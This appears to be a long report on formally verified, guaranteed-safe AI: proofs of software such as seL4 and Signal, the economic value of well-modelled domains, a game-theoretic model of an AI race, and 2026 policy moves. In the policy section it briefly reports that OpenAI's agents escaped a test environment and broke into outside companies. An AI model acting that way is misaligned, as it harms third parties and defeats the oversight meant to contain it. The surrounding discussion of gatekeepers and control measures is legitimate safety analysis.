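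One-byte arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 255. If a broken sensor reports a level of 250 and the AI requests the full 12, the first sum is 252, and the second, which should be 260, comes out as 4. Both conditions hold, so the gatekeeper runs the pump at full power into a tank that is apparently overflowing.

Tests with realistic levels would never reveal this fault. A proof attempt would reveal it, because the rule about starting again from 0 is part of the processor's definition, and the verifier has to consider all 256 levels and 13 pump settings. The engineers could then store the sums in two bytes, and the proof would succeed for all 3,328 combinations. They wouldn't need ten years of meter readings to justify the model of the processor.

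They would still need those readings for the town. The corrected proof shows that the program applies its rule correctly to whatever number the sensor sends, but not that the number is right or that the town will draw at most 10 units. It also assumes that the processor has no defective transistor and that nobody bypasses the gatekeeper by switching the pump on by hand. The specification might also be wrong. Software is the best-modelled domain because a lot can happen in it before any of these outside assumptions matters.

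### A kernel and a helicopter

Researchers had verified important software long before AI could help. In 2009, they published a proof for seL4, a *microkernel*, which is a small version of an operating system's core. The core controls what memory and devices each program may use. seL4 keeps programs apart, so an attacker who takes over an unimportant one can't use it to reach a critical one.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of software in its HACMS programme under Kathleen Fisher, who has since become ARIA's chief executive. Ammann recounts that the verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that a proof about software can hold up against determined attackers. But keeping hackers away from a helicopter's controls doesn't show that the helicopter will stay in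 the air, just as the check of Perseverance's landing computer didn't cover the landing.

The main obstacle was the effort of verification, which has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. Proofcraft (2026), the company that extends seL4's proofs, finished proving the kernel's code correct on 64-bit Arm processors in 2024. In 2025 it proved that programs can't alter one another's data without permission, and in August 2026 that they can't learn one another's secrets. A version of the kernel for cars and other machines that run critical and less critical tasks together took years to verify. That proof, completed in June 2026, covers only RISC-V processors, and Proofcraft still has to adapt it for Arm.

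Conservatism can also make verified software less useful. The seL4 proof about secrets used to require a fixed timetable, so developers had to decide in advance how much processor time each group of programs would get and keep to it for as long as the system ran. This made the protection hard to use. In June 2026, Proofcraft delivered a verified change that lets a system switch between timetables, for example with longer turns while it starts up and shorter ones afterwards. The engineers could remove the restriction by redesigning the system and verifying the new design, which grid operators can't do with the weather.

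### What AI proved in 2026

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind published a much larger result. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved key security properties of Signal, the encryption system behind the messaging app of the same name. The agents worked from the machine code that a processor runs, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

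AI models first helped to turn Signal's security goals into precise specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Other agents then searched for proofs in Lean, a language whose small core program, or kernel, checks each step. The system accepted a proof only after Lean had confirmed it against the approved specification. The properties include *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means that a conversation can become private again after a theft.

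Schneier (2026) reports in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* that the project took four weeks. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, a ratio of 250 to 1.

Nobody needs to read the millions of lines that a commenter on Schneier's blog asked about, because Lean checks them. The trusted lines would fill fewer than three paperbacks, using the commenter's figure of about 10,000 lines per paperback. The agents also marked 1% of the code for a second look by human experts. The agents used their own judgement to choose that code, but Lean would still check the proofs for the rest. The more serious risk is an error in a specification that the experts had already approved.

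DeepMind's researchers checked for this by running the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws that its developers had since fixed. It found the flaws and showed that those versions couldn't be verified, so the specifications were at least strict enough to exclude some real mistakes. The analysis found no new flaws in the parts of the current version that it covered. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, those parts didn't include group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, or the generation of keys. The proof also left out *side channels*, by which an attacker learns a secret from physical traces such as timing. No proof about encryption can protect a user if someone else has their unlocked phone.

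Other projects in 2026 were smaller but suggest that the Signal result wasn't a special case:

- Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of Move, a language for financial contracts that run on a blockchain. The part is the *borrow checker*, which stops programs from using the same data in conflicting ways. Lean (2026) reports that this took 39,000 lines and 27 working days with the AI model Claude, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.
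- A Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 standard textbook algorithms and data structures in F*, another proof language. The proofs came to more than 100,000 lines and took weeks, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).
- Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for the company's own cryptographic library, with AI agents helping to write them. The first releases cover two standard algorithms, one of them designed to resist quantum computers.

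The Move project was about four to five times faster than the estimate, a large gain but much smaller than one might expect from the Signal figures. Claude repaired broken proofs, repeated known patterns and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and working out how to reason about calls between functions took two days. The project used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models have since overtaken them, so the division of labour may already have changed.

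*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using automatic tools to translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, then using two AI provers to help prove that the code matches a specification. If the translator makes a mistake, the proof applies to a slightly different program from the original. The Signal project avoided this risk by starting from machine code, but it needed a precise description of an Arm processor, and that description is among the 26,000 trusted lines.

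In mathematics, no physical system has to match the model. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle reached gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote machine-checked proofs for all its solutions. AI has advanced a long way since.

### What cheap proofs can do for a grid

Ammann distinguishes the *scale* of verification, from toy examples to software people use, from its *scope*, the kinds of system that anyone can describe formally. The 2026 results are mainly about scale. HACMS had already shown that software could be verified and made secure, and AI has made the work much faster.

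Some of the difficulties with grids and aircraft also come from scale. Verifiers of neural networks for dispatch ran out of time on large grids, and better automatic provers might tighten the bounds. AI could search for Lyapunov functions, or redo the comparison of ACAS X with its safe regions after each change to the table. If proofs become easy enough to produce, an operator could also have separate ones for many more failures and times of day.

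Problems of scope are harder to solve this way. Dickson predicted that AI would help more with proving than with modelling and specification, and the record so far mostly supports him. AI models helped write the Signal specifications, but the code and the processor's documentation already contained a full account of the behaviour to be specified. Grid engineers often have to get the equivalent information from thousands of companies or measure it themselves.

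Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. She also thinks it is an open question how much AI can help when nobody can be sure that the AI is reliable. A checker can catch a bad proof, but not an important omission in a plausible model drafted by an AI. Software reviewers can compare the model with the code, but in a power grid the omission may be a setting inside someone else's equipment. For example, a proof could not have revealed when the transformer near Granada would disconnect.

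## How much economic value lies in well-modelled domains

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but a proof still needs a model, and most paid work has no model good enough to support a proof. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be covered if people used powerful AI only for tasks where they can verify that an answer is correct and is the only correct one.

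The closest thing to a published estimate is a diagram in the 2024 programme thesis, where Dalrymple compares the profit from AI that runs only inside systems with quantitative guarantees to the profit from unrestricted AI. The diagram puts the restricted profit at 3% of the unrestricted profit as people then perceived it, 6% as they would perceive it after a successful programme, and 20% in reality after such a programme. Dalrymple hoped for more than 5% during the years before it became safe to lift the restriction. These figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements, but they come from an advocate of the approach, and even the highest would mean giving up four fifths of the profit.

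### Fifteen per cent of output

Official statistics don't sort work by how well anyone can model it, so a rough estimate has to start from whole industries. In the American national accounts, utilities produce between 1% and 2% of output, transport and warehousing between 3% and 4%, and manufacturing about 10%. Together they produce roughly 15%, or $4.5 trillion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion.

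This total could be too low, because other industries also make decisions that engineers can model. Amazon's inventory orders, for example, count as retail. Adding retail and wholesale trade would bring the total to a little over a quarter. The total could also be too high, because a power company employs lawyers, salespeople and complaints staff whose work no grid model describes.

Even for the decisions that engineers can model, AI saves only a percentage of the cost. A better estimate of the value is therefore:

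value = industry output × costs the decisions control, as a share of output × saving on those costs

Amazon's trial cut stock by 12%, and the home energy controllers cut costs by about 12% compared with a simple baseline, so 10% is a reasonable middle figure for the saving. The share of costs is harder to guess. The table applies three sets of assumptions to the 15% of American output.

| Assumptions | Costs controlled | Saving | Share of the whole economy | Value a year |
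|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5% | 0.04% | $11 billion |
| Middle | 20% | 10% | 0.3% | $90 billion |
| High | 50% | 15% | 1.1% | $340 billion |

The high case is less extreme than it looks because economists measure an industry's output as value added, which excludes the fuel and materials it buys. Better dispatch mostly saves fuel, so the costs it could reduce can be large relative to the industry's output. The middle case, however, is only 2% of the three industries' output.

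### The rest of the economy

The commenter asked for a fraction, which also depends on how much AI could add everywhere else. Let s be the well-modelled share of output, and suppose that AI adds k times as much per dollar of output in the rest of the economy as it does there. The restricted uses then account for this share of AI's total value:

s / (s + k(1 − s))

With s at 15%, the share is 15% if AI is equally useful everywhere (k = 1). It falls to 8% if AI is twice as useful elsewhere and to about 3% if it is five times as useful. If AI is only half as useful elsewhere, the share rises to 26%.

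If profit is proportional to value, Dalrymple's three figures imply that k is about 5.7, 2.8 and 0.7. The optimistic 20% therefore requires AI to be more useful in factories, warehouses and power stations than in the rest of the economy. That could be true if unreliability mainly limits AI's value, but it is harder to believe if AI's greatest strengths are in language and programming.

The formula gives a high estimate of the value available under the restriction, because it counts every gain in the three industries as provable. If engineers could prove only half of the gains safe, each percentage would halve. The commenter also requires that there be only one correct answer, which would exclude still more, since many schedules and settings are almost equally good.

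The restricted share also changes over time. When general-purpose models get better at writing or legal work, k rises and the share falls, even if certified systems are improving too. Better modelling tools raise s, which increases the share.

### Cooling two buildings

Cooling large buildings seems a good candidate for guaranteed safe AI, since the physics is familiar and the aim is simply to use less energy while staying within limits. Engineers have also measured the gain. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provides building management systems, at a university campus and at a site combining shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

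Each site had a *chiller plant*, which cools the water that carries heat out of the building. Engineers usually run such plants with fixed rules based on experience and basic physics. Among other methods, the researchers alternated daily between those rules and the learned controller, so that both ran in similar weather. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

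Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements and considers 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predict how much energy each combination would use and how it would affect 24 quantities that must stay within limits. The controller discards any combination predicted to break a limit, then usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Sometimes it tries a less certain option to learn from the result. The engineers retrained the controller every day on all the data collected so far.

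To allow for error, the controller adds a margin based on how much the networks disagree. A combination passes if:

predicted value + α × disagreement ≤ limit

In an invented example, the chilled water must stay below 7°C, the networks predict 6.6°C on average, and their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3°C. With α = 1, the total is 6.9°C and the combination passes. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, in which case they agree closely and the margin is too small.

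Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the settings stayed within their limits, but not that future measurements, such as temperatures, would do so, because that depends on the predictions being right. They accepted small violations and made manual adjustments when necessary. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could return control to the ordinary rules. The trials therefore had something like a gatekeeper and a backup controller, and they produced their savings without a safety proof.

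A proof would need a world model of each building. Luo and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that nobody has to develop, validate and maintain a detailed physical model for every site. They note that such models take substantial effort, which is hard to justify for an older building unless its owner already plans a major upgrade.

An invented example shows how modelling costs and safety constraints could affect the return. A building spends $400,000 a year on electricity for its chillers, and a learned controller saves 10%, or $40,000. If the controller needs a validated model that costs $150,000 to build and $15,000 a year to maintain, the model pays for itself in six years. If staying provably safe reduces the saving to 7%, the payback period rises to more than eleven years.

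Worldwide savings on cooling would be large in dollars but small as a share of the economy. Luo and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that space cooling uses around 10% of the world's electricity. If the world uses 28,000 terawatt-hours a year at an average price of $100 per megawatt-hour (both round figures), cooling costs $280 billion a year. Savings of 9% to 13% would be worth $25 billion to $36 billion, which is less than 0.04% of world output.

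Even that figure is too high, because the 10% includes home air conditioners, which have no chiller plant. The trials also counted only the plant's energy use and left out the fans that move air around the building. If chiller plants account for a quarter of the total, the savings would be $6 billion to $9 billion.

Cooling savings matter more where cooling is a large part of the energy bill. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a similar system that the Canadian telecoms company TELUS developed with the Vector Institute, an AI research centre. Cooling takes about 40% of the energy at the company's network sites, so a 10% saving on cooling would cut a site's total energy use by about 4%.

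Adoption seems to have been slow. In March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still based its case for learned cooling of commercial buildings on the two trials, which it distinguished from a broad and lasting rollout. It left out Google's data centres because no public primary source had established that the controller there used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, say their core algorithm is similar to the one in those data centres. Even if the data centres count, a measured saving of about a tenth did not make the method standard within four years. A guarantee might have persuaded some building owners, but it would also have made each installation more expensive.

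### What the restriction leaves out

In his comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro argued that restricting AI to proven answers sacrifices little value, because a system that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved as well as an AI agent can.

This is plausible for dispatching power on a grid, where engineers formally specified the problem long ago. In most other work, formalising the problem is the hard part. Someone who asks for a tactful letter to a landlord can recognise a good one but can't state the conditions that make it good. The same is true of teaching a class, negotiating a contract or comforting a friend. General-purpose AI is useful for such tasks because people can describe them loosely.

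Most biology also falls outside the permitted domains. Whether a new molecule will help a patient, for example, depends on the body, which nobody designed. Some biomedical work could still qualify because it concerns equipment and procedures that people designed. Ammann lists possible applications of this kind in the 2026 thesis, including medical-device controllers, bioreactor monitoring and clinical trial design.

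Economic policy has a similar problem. Ammann says the goal in macroeconomic modelling, climate science and epidemiology is to make models easier to audit and combine, "not certified autonomy", and suggests that proofs may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. Such a proof could show that a forecast of 2% inflation follows from the stated assumptions, but not that raising interest rates will keep inflation below 3%.

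The restriction would also exclude much of AI research. A proof can show that a faster training program computes the same result as the old one, but not that a new design will learn better, which researchers usually discover by training it. Ammann's post counts autonomous research and self-improvement among the abilities that make AI dangerous, so excluding them may be an advantage for safety. But this exclusion may cost an AI company more than any other, because better research improves everything else the company sells.

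### Applications worth hundreds of millions

Ammann wants each application area in ARIA's programme to be able to produce benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year once the technology is mature. That fits Dalrymple's earlier aim of a field worth billions, since £300 million a year forever is worth £6 billion today at a discount rate of 5%.

General-purpose AI already operates on a much larger scale. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of $68 billion a year. Matching that rate would take 170 such applications at £300 million each (about $400 million at $1.33 to the pound). Ammann's list has 39 entries, from compilers to water treatment. At $400 million each, they would be worth $15.6 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue for that one quarter.

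The comparison gives a sense of scale, but revenue and ARIA's figure measure different things. Revenue includes only what customers pay. If someone pays $20 for help worth $200 to them, only the $20 counts, and if a customer uses the model to produce spam, the payment counts but the harm to others isn't subtracted. ARIA's figure is meant to include social benefits that nobody pays for. It is also a minimum for choosing projects, not a forecast, and one entry on the list, such as energy dispatch, could contain several applications.

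The estimate from industry output makes the comparison less one-sided. Its middle case, $90 billion a year in the United States alone, is higher than Anthropic's annual rate. But Anthropic is only one of several large AI companies, and the $90 billion assumes that every suitable US business has adopted the technology.

### Customers who would otherwise refuse

These figures may still understate the value of proofs, because customers who now refuse AI might accept it with a guarantee. Ammann argues that when people can't check what AI produces, society suffers security incidents and also loses useful applications that nobody adopts for lack of trust. Dalrymple made a similar case in 2024, writing that a gatekeeper would open up business activities in which reliability matters more than it does in entertainment, media, advertising and sales.

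Whether a guarantee adds economic value depends on how many more operators adopt a controller because of it and how much it reduces performance. Suppose an uncertified controller saves 10% and 30% of operators would use it, so the average industry-wide saving is 3%. A certified controller saves only 7%, but 60% of operators would use it, including the original 30%. The average saving is then 4.2%, which is 40% higher than without the guarantee.

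If operators can choose between certified and uncertified AI, the industry does better still. The 30% who don't need a proof keep their 10% saving, another 30% use the certified version, and the average saving across the industry is 5.1%. In this example, making certified AI available raises the average saving, but requiring it would lose part of that gain. Trust is therefore a good commercial reason to develop certified AI, but a ban on uncertified AI would have to be justified by harm to people other than the operator.

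Such harm can be very costly without ever appearing in anyone's revenue. Suppose an uncertified controller has a 1% chance each year of causing a failure that costs the public £20 billion. The expected loss is £200 million a year, so a guarantee that halves the risk is worth £100 million a year, the bottom of ARIA's range. Even without the guarantee, there is a 90% chance that no failure would happen in a given decade, in which case the operator's accounts would show only the cost of the guarantee.

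The guarantee can halve the risk only if the model covers the likely failures, which it did not in the blackouts of 1996 and 2025.

Advocates can also reply that the value of many small systems adds up. Ammann expects other developers to build the most consequential applications after the programme ends, using its open-source tools. Whether they do will depend largely on the cost of modelling. If AI assistants cut the cost of the building model from $150,000 to $15,000, and its upkeep from $15,000 to $1,500 a year, even the cautious controller that saves 7% would pay for its model in about seven months. Thousands of older buildings might then be worth certifying. Someone would still have to check each model against the real building, and that work is harder to automate.

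### The same jobs without a proof

Certified controllers may soon have to compete with general-purpose AI in well-modelled domains. For example, a power company or retailer might give a language model access to an ordinary solver and have an employee approve the result.

Language-model agents for inventory and power systems already include parts of this arrangement. Most of the evidence about them comes from tests, so it doesn't show that companies can rely on general-purpose AI to do the work unsupervised.

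General-purpose models are also doing technical work in fields that the restriction would largely exclude. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This did not require a formal model of biology, because the task was to reproduce existing software.

Competition of this kind reduces the value a proof can add. Suppose a certified controller would save 10% of costs, and a general-purpose model with a solver and a human supervisor already saves 8%. The proof then adds only 2 percentage points, and the $90 billion in the middle estimate shrinks to $18 billion. Any further value would have to come from preventing rare disasters or from decisions that nobody has time to approve.

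## Whether competing developers would accept the restriction

A developer that uses AI only where it can prove the results safe gives up a lot of profit, and a rival without this limit may overtake it. In an appendix to the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple uses a small game-theoretic model to argue that rivals might accept the restriction anyway. Each would have to believe that unrestricted AI is very dangerous, that the restriction will end within about fifteen years, and that the other side will accept it too.

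### A race between two players

Two players, which could be countries or companies, are racing to develop superhuman AI. Each chooses either *safe design*, which means using such AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, or *mainstream* development without that limit. Both players receive 0 if there is an AI accident, whoever caused it. If a player wins the race with mainstream AI that causes no accident, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 0.1.

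Dalrymple intends the restriction to be temporary. The players would use safely designed AI to build defences against rogue AI, and after T years they could lift the restriction. Until then, safe design yields only a share a₀ of the value of mainstream AI. Later years count for less, by a factor of g = 1/1.0533 a year, which Dalrymple based on the US interest rate at the time. The overall share of mainstream value that safe design keeps is then:

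a = a₀(1 − gᵀ) + gᵀ

For a successful programme, Dalrymple assumes T = 10 years and a₀ = 16.9%, a more exact version of the 20% in his diagram. Since g¹⁰ is about 0.595, a is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 66%. Nine tenths of a comes from the years after the restriction ends.

The remaining assumptions concern accidents and who wins. The chance of an accident is 50% if mainstream AI wins and 0.6% if safe design wins. Players who make the same choice each win half the time, but safe design beats a mainstream rival only 5% of the time. If safe design wins, the loser still gets 99% of the winner's value, because Dalrymple expects the winner to share the benefits. The expected payoffs to one player follow:

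- Both choose safe design: 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) ≈ 0.66
- Safe design against a mainstream rival: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08
- Mainstream against a safe rival: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51
- Both choose mainstream: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28

| Player's own choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
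| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does better by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is safe design (0.66 against 0.51) or mainstream (0.28 against 0.08). "All safe" and "all mainstream" are therefore both *Nash equilibria*, outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It differs from a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which mainstream would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

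Trust decides which equilibrium the players reach. If q is the probability that the rival chooses safe design, a player should do so too when:

0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) ≥ 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q)

A player does better by holding back only if q, the probability that the other player also holds back, is at least 57%. Two players who each think the other is 50% likely to hold back will therefore both race, although each would be more than twice as well off if neither did.

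### Beliefs about risk and time

A player who chooses mainstream against a safe rival is taking a gamble that usually pays 1 unless there is an accident. "All safe" is stable only if holding back is worth at least as much as that gamble, which in Dalrymple's model means:

a ≥ 1.01 × (1 − accident risk)

The table shows the smallest a₀ that meets this condition, for different accident risks and lengths of restriction. The other assumptions stay the same.

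| Accident risk of mainstream AI | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 23% | 51% |
| 20% | 16% | 53% | 65% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 61% | 78% | 83% | 86% | 91% |

If the players believe the risk is 50%, they could accept a ten-year restriction even if safe design earned nothing during it. At 10%, safe design would have to earn 78% of what mainstream AI earns, far more than even Dalrymple's optimistic estimate of the value in well-modelled domains. Raising a₀ from 5% to 20% over ten years adds only 6 percentage points to a, whereas lowering the believed risk from 50% to 20% raises the a they require by 30 points.

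The thesis set a target for the programme: the restriction should last less than 15 years, and the restricted AI should provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. If the risk is 50%, 5% of the value is enough for restrictions of up to about 14 years. The target is therefore roughly right at that level of risk, but a different risk could change this result substantially.

Dalrymple's diagram also shows how much depends on time. He put the perception in 2024 at 30 years and 3% of the value, which he labels "deadlock" because both players would rather race than hold back together. A successful programme was meant to change the perception to 13 years and 6%, where "all safe" is just stable (0.53 against 0.50). The drop to 13 years would be enough to make "all safe" stable even if the value stayed at 3%, whereas the rise to 6% alone would leave the players in deadlock.

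The 50% is a guess, which Dalrymple calls "minimally confident" because a guess in the middle can't be wrong by more than 50 percentage points. Leaders of AI companies have mostly given lower figures or none. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

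The essay nevertheless concludes that a 10% risk could be enough for an agreement. In its model, the alternative to racing is that nobody builds superhuman AI, which leaves everyone where they are now. If winning is a gain of W and disaster a loss of D compared with that, a mutual pause is stable when:

risk > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In Dalrymple's model, with a at 66%, a player who is holding back would lose 0.66 in an accident and gain 0.34 by winning, so disaster is only about twice as bad as winning is good. The essay's formula then gives a threshold of 34%, which matches the model's break-even risk.

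The two models therefore differ mainly in the value assigned to a catastrophe. On Dalrymple's scale, human extinction is no worse than losing all future income from AI. An investor may value a company that way, but a government that cares about its citizens' survival should accept a restriction at a much lower risk of catastrophe.

The break-even risk also depends on how patient the parties are. With a discount rate of 1%, which Dalrymple also considers, the break-even risk for the ten-year restriction falls from 34% to about 9%. For investors who want a return of 15% a year, it is 63%. A restriction that suits governments may therefore be unacceptable to the companies they regulate.

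Short restrictions are much easier to accept. Even at a 10% accident risk, the players could agree to stop for up to about 21 months without any income from safe design.

### Changing the assumptions

If mainstream AI has a 50% accident risk, "all safe" would remain stable until the risk for safe design reached about 24%. That leaves a wide margin for error in the assumed risk of 0.6%, which looks far too low given how often models of well-understood systems have been wrong.

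Agreement depends more on sharing the benefits than on proofs of safety. In a race between two safe designs, each player would do better to defect if the loser kept less than about half of the winner's value instead of 99%. Two countries could both use proofs and still fail to agree because neither trusted the other to share the benefits.

Changing safe design's 5% chance of beating a mainstream rival would have little effect on whether "all safe" is stable, but it would greatly change how sure each developer must be that its rival will also choose safe design. If the chance were 30%, a developer would need to be only 28% sure instead of 57%. If it were above about 37%, safe design would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Better tools for certified AI could therefore help even without an agreement, though a developer limited to grids and warehouses seems unlikely to have a 30% chance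 of winning a race to superhuman AI.

The model's assumption that the restriction will end is a harder problem. Certified grid controllers and supply chains could make society harder to attack, but someone would still have to build the other defences needed to release unrestricted AI safely. If the restriction never ends, safe design must keep 51% of mainstream value even at a 50% accident risk, and the value of the permitted domains determines whether developers would accept the restriction.

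The players also have to agree about the risk. If one believes it is 50% and the other 10%, the less worried player will race, because it expects a payoff of about 0.89 from racing against a safe rival and only 0.66 from holding back too. A player who expects to win also needs more confidence that its rival will hold back. If it has an 80% chance of winning when both race, it needs to be 69% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

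Trust becomes even harder with more players. If a single mainstream rival is enough to spoil the arrangement, rivals decide independently, and the payoffs are otherwise unchanged, a player with five rivals needs to be 89% sure that each one will accept the restriction. With ten rivals, the figure rises to 94%.

Open-weight models make it hard even to count the parties that would have to accept the restriction. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A promise by developers to use safe design would not cover the models they had already released.

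The model does not include enforcement. At a 10% accident risk, "all safe" would become stable if developers faced a penalty of about 0.23 for choosing mainstream, nearly a quarter of the value of winning the race. In money, that penalty would probably be large, since at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in more than the whole £59 million budget of ARIA's programme in half a day.

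### Attempts to hold back in 2026

By May 2026, Ammann had shifted ARIA's programme because international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely. In the following months, companies and governments discussed restraint more openly, but not in the form ARIA had proposed.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

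These appeals are evidence that some developers would hold back if others did. They don't show whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in either game may want a joint agreement. In a stag hunt, the agreement only needs a way for each side to verify that the other is complying, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also needs penalties, because each side would gain by cheating.

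Companies may not be free to agree to the restriction by themselves. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause. An agreement between rivals to sell only certified systems could raise the same question, so governments would probably have to take part.

The United States and China, the governments that matter most, agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the two sides plan to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed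 to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

Competition continued, and BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that during the same visit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

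In Dalrymple's model, shared tests and an alert channel could still be useful because they affect what each side believes about the risk and about the other side. Incidents can change these beliefs quickly. Axios reports that even Altman was rattled in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. But neither shared tests nor alerts would show that a country was using its most powerful AI only with proofs.

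Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which it wants to secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for it: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks, independent experts should check how developers manage them, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. None of the four requires a proof. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

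The proposal followed a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the institute's warning that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques can keep more capable systems safe. This is a reason to doubt very low estimates of the accident risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk is nearer 10% or 50%.

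Proofs could in principle help rivals trust each other. Dalrymple wanted the programme's tools to be open source partly so that countries could check certificates from one another's AI systems. But a valid certificate for one system wouldn't rule out the possibility that the rival was running an uncertified one elsewhere. Inspectors would also need information about the rival's data centres, which a proof checker can't provide.

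### Licensing one industry at a time

A country can restrict AI in a single industry without a global agreement. A power company that uses a certified controller won't lose customers to a foreign company with an uncertified one, because customers can't connect their homes to a foreign grid. If the regulator requires every domestic operator to use certified controllers, no operator gains an advantage by refusing, and the operators don't have to trust one another.

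ARIA compares the guarantees it wants for AI to the ones people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Regulators in both industries license equipment and operators without waiting for other industries to adopt the same standards.

Several industries already have rules that could serve as models:

- **Medicines.** A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, whatever AI system it used to find it.
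- **Power grids.** In Texas, the pessimistic assumption that planners make about undocumented data centres gives owners a reason to disclose their settings.
- **Essential services.** Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for health, energy and water, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would also cover data centres, require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and increase fines.

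None of these rules requires a machine-checked proof that an AI controller is safe, so they show that sector rules can work, but not that this one would. The British bill does illustrate the political advantage. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, but it isn't delaying the cybersecurity bill.

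The advantage is smaller for products that cross borders, as the wait for European acceptance of ACAS Xa showed. Similarly, a certified factory may lose business to cheaper imports.

Another option is for the law to make operators liable for the damage their AI causes, rather than require a certificate, and let them decide whether a proof is worth buying. In the earlier example, a guarantee halves a 1% annual risk of a £20 billion failure, which is worth £100 million a year to the public. An operator that had to pay for all the damage would buy that guarantee if it cost £30 million a year.

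But a company worth £2 billion can lose at most £2 billion, even if it is liable for £20 billion. Halving the risk saves it only £10 million a year, so it will refuse the guarantee. Liability therefore works worst for the rare disasters that proofs are meant to prevent. A regulator could make operators insure against the full loss or require the certificate directly.

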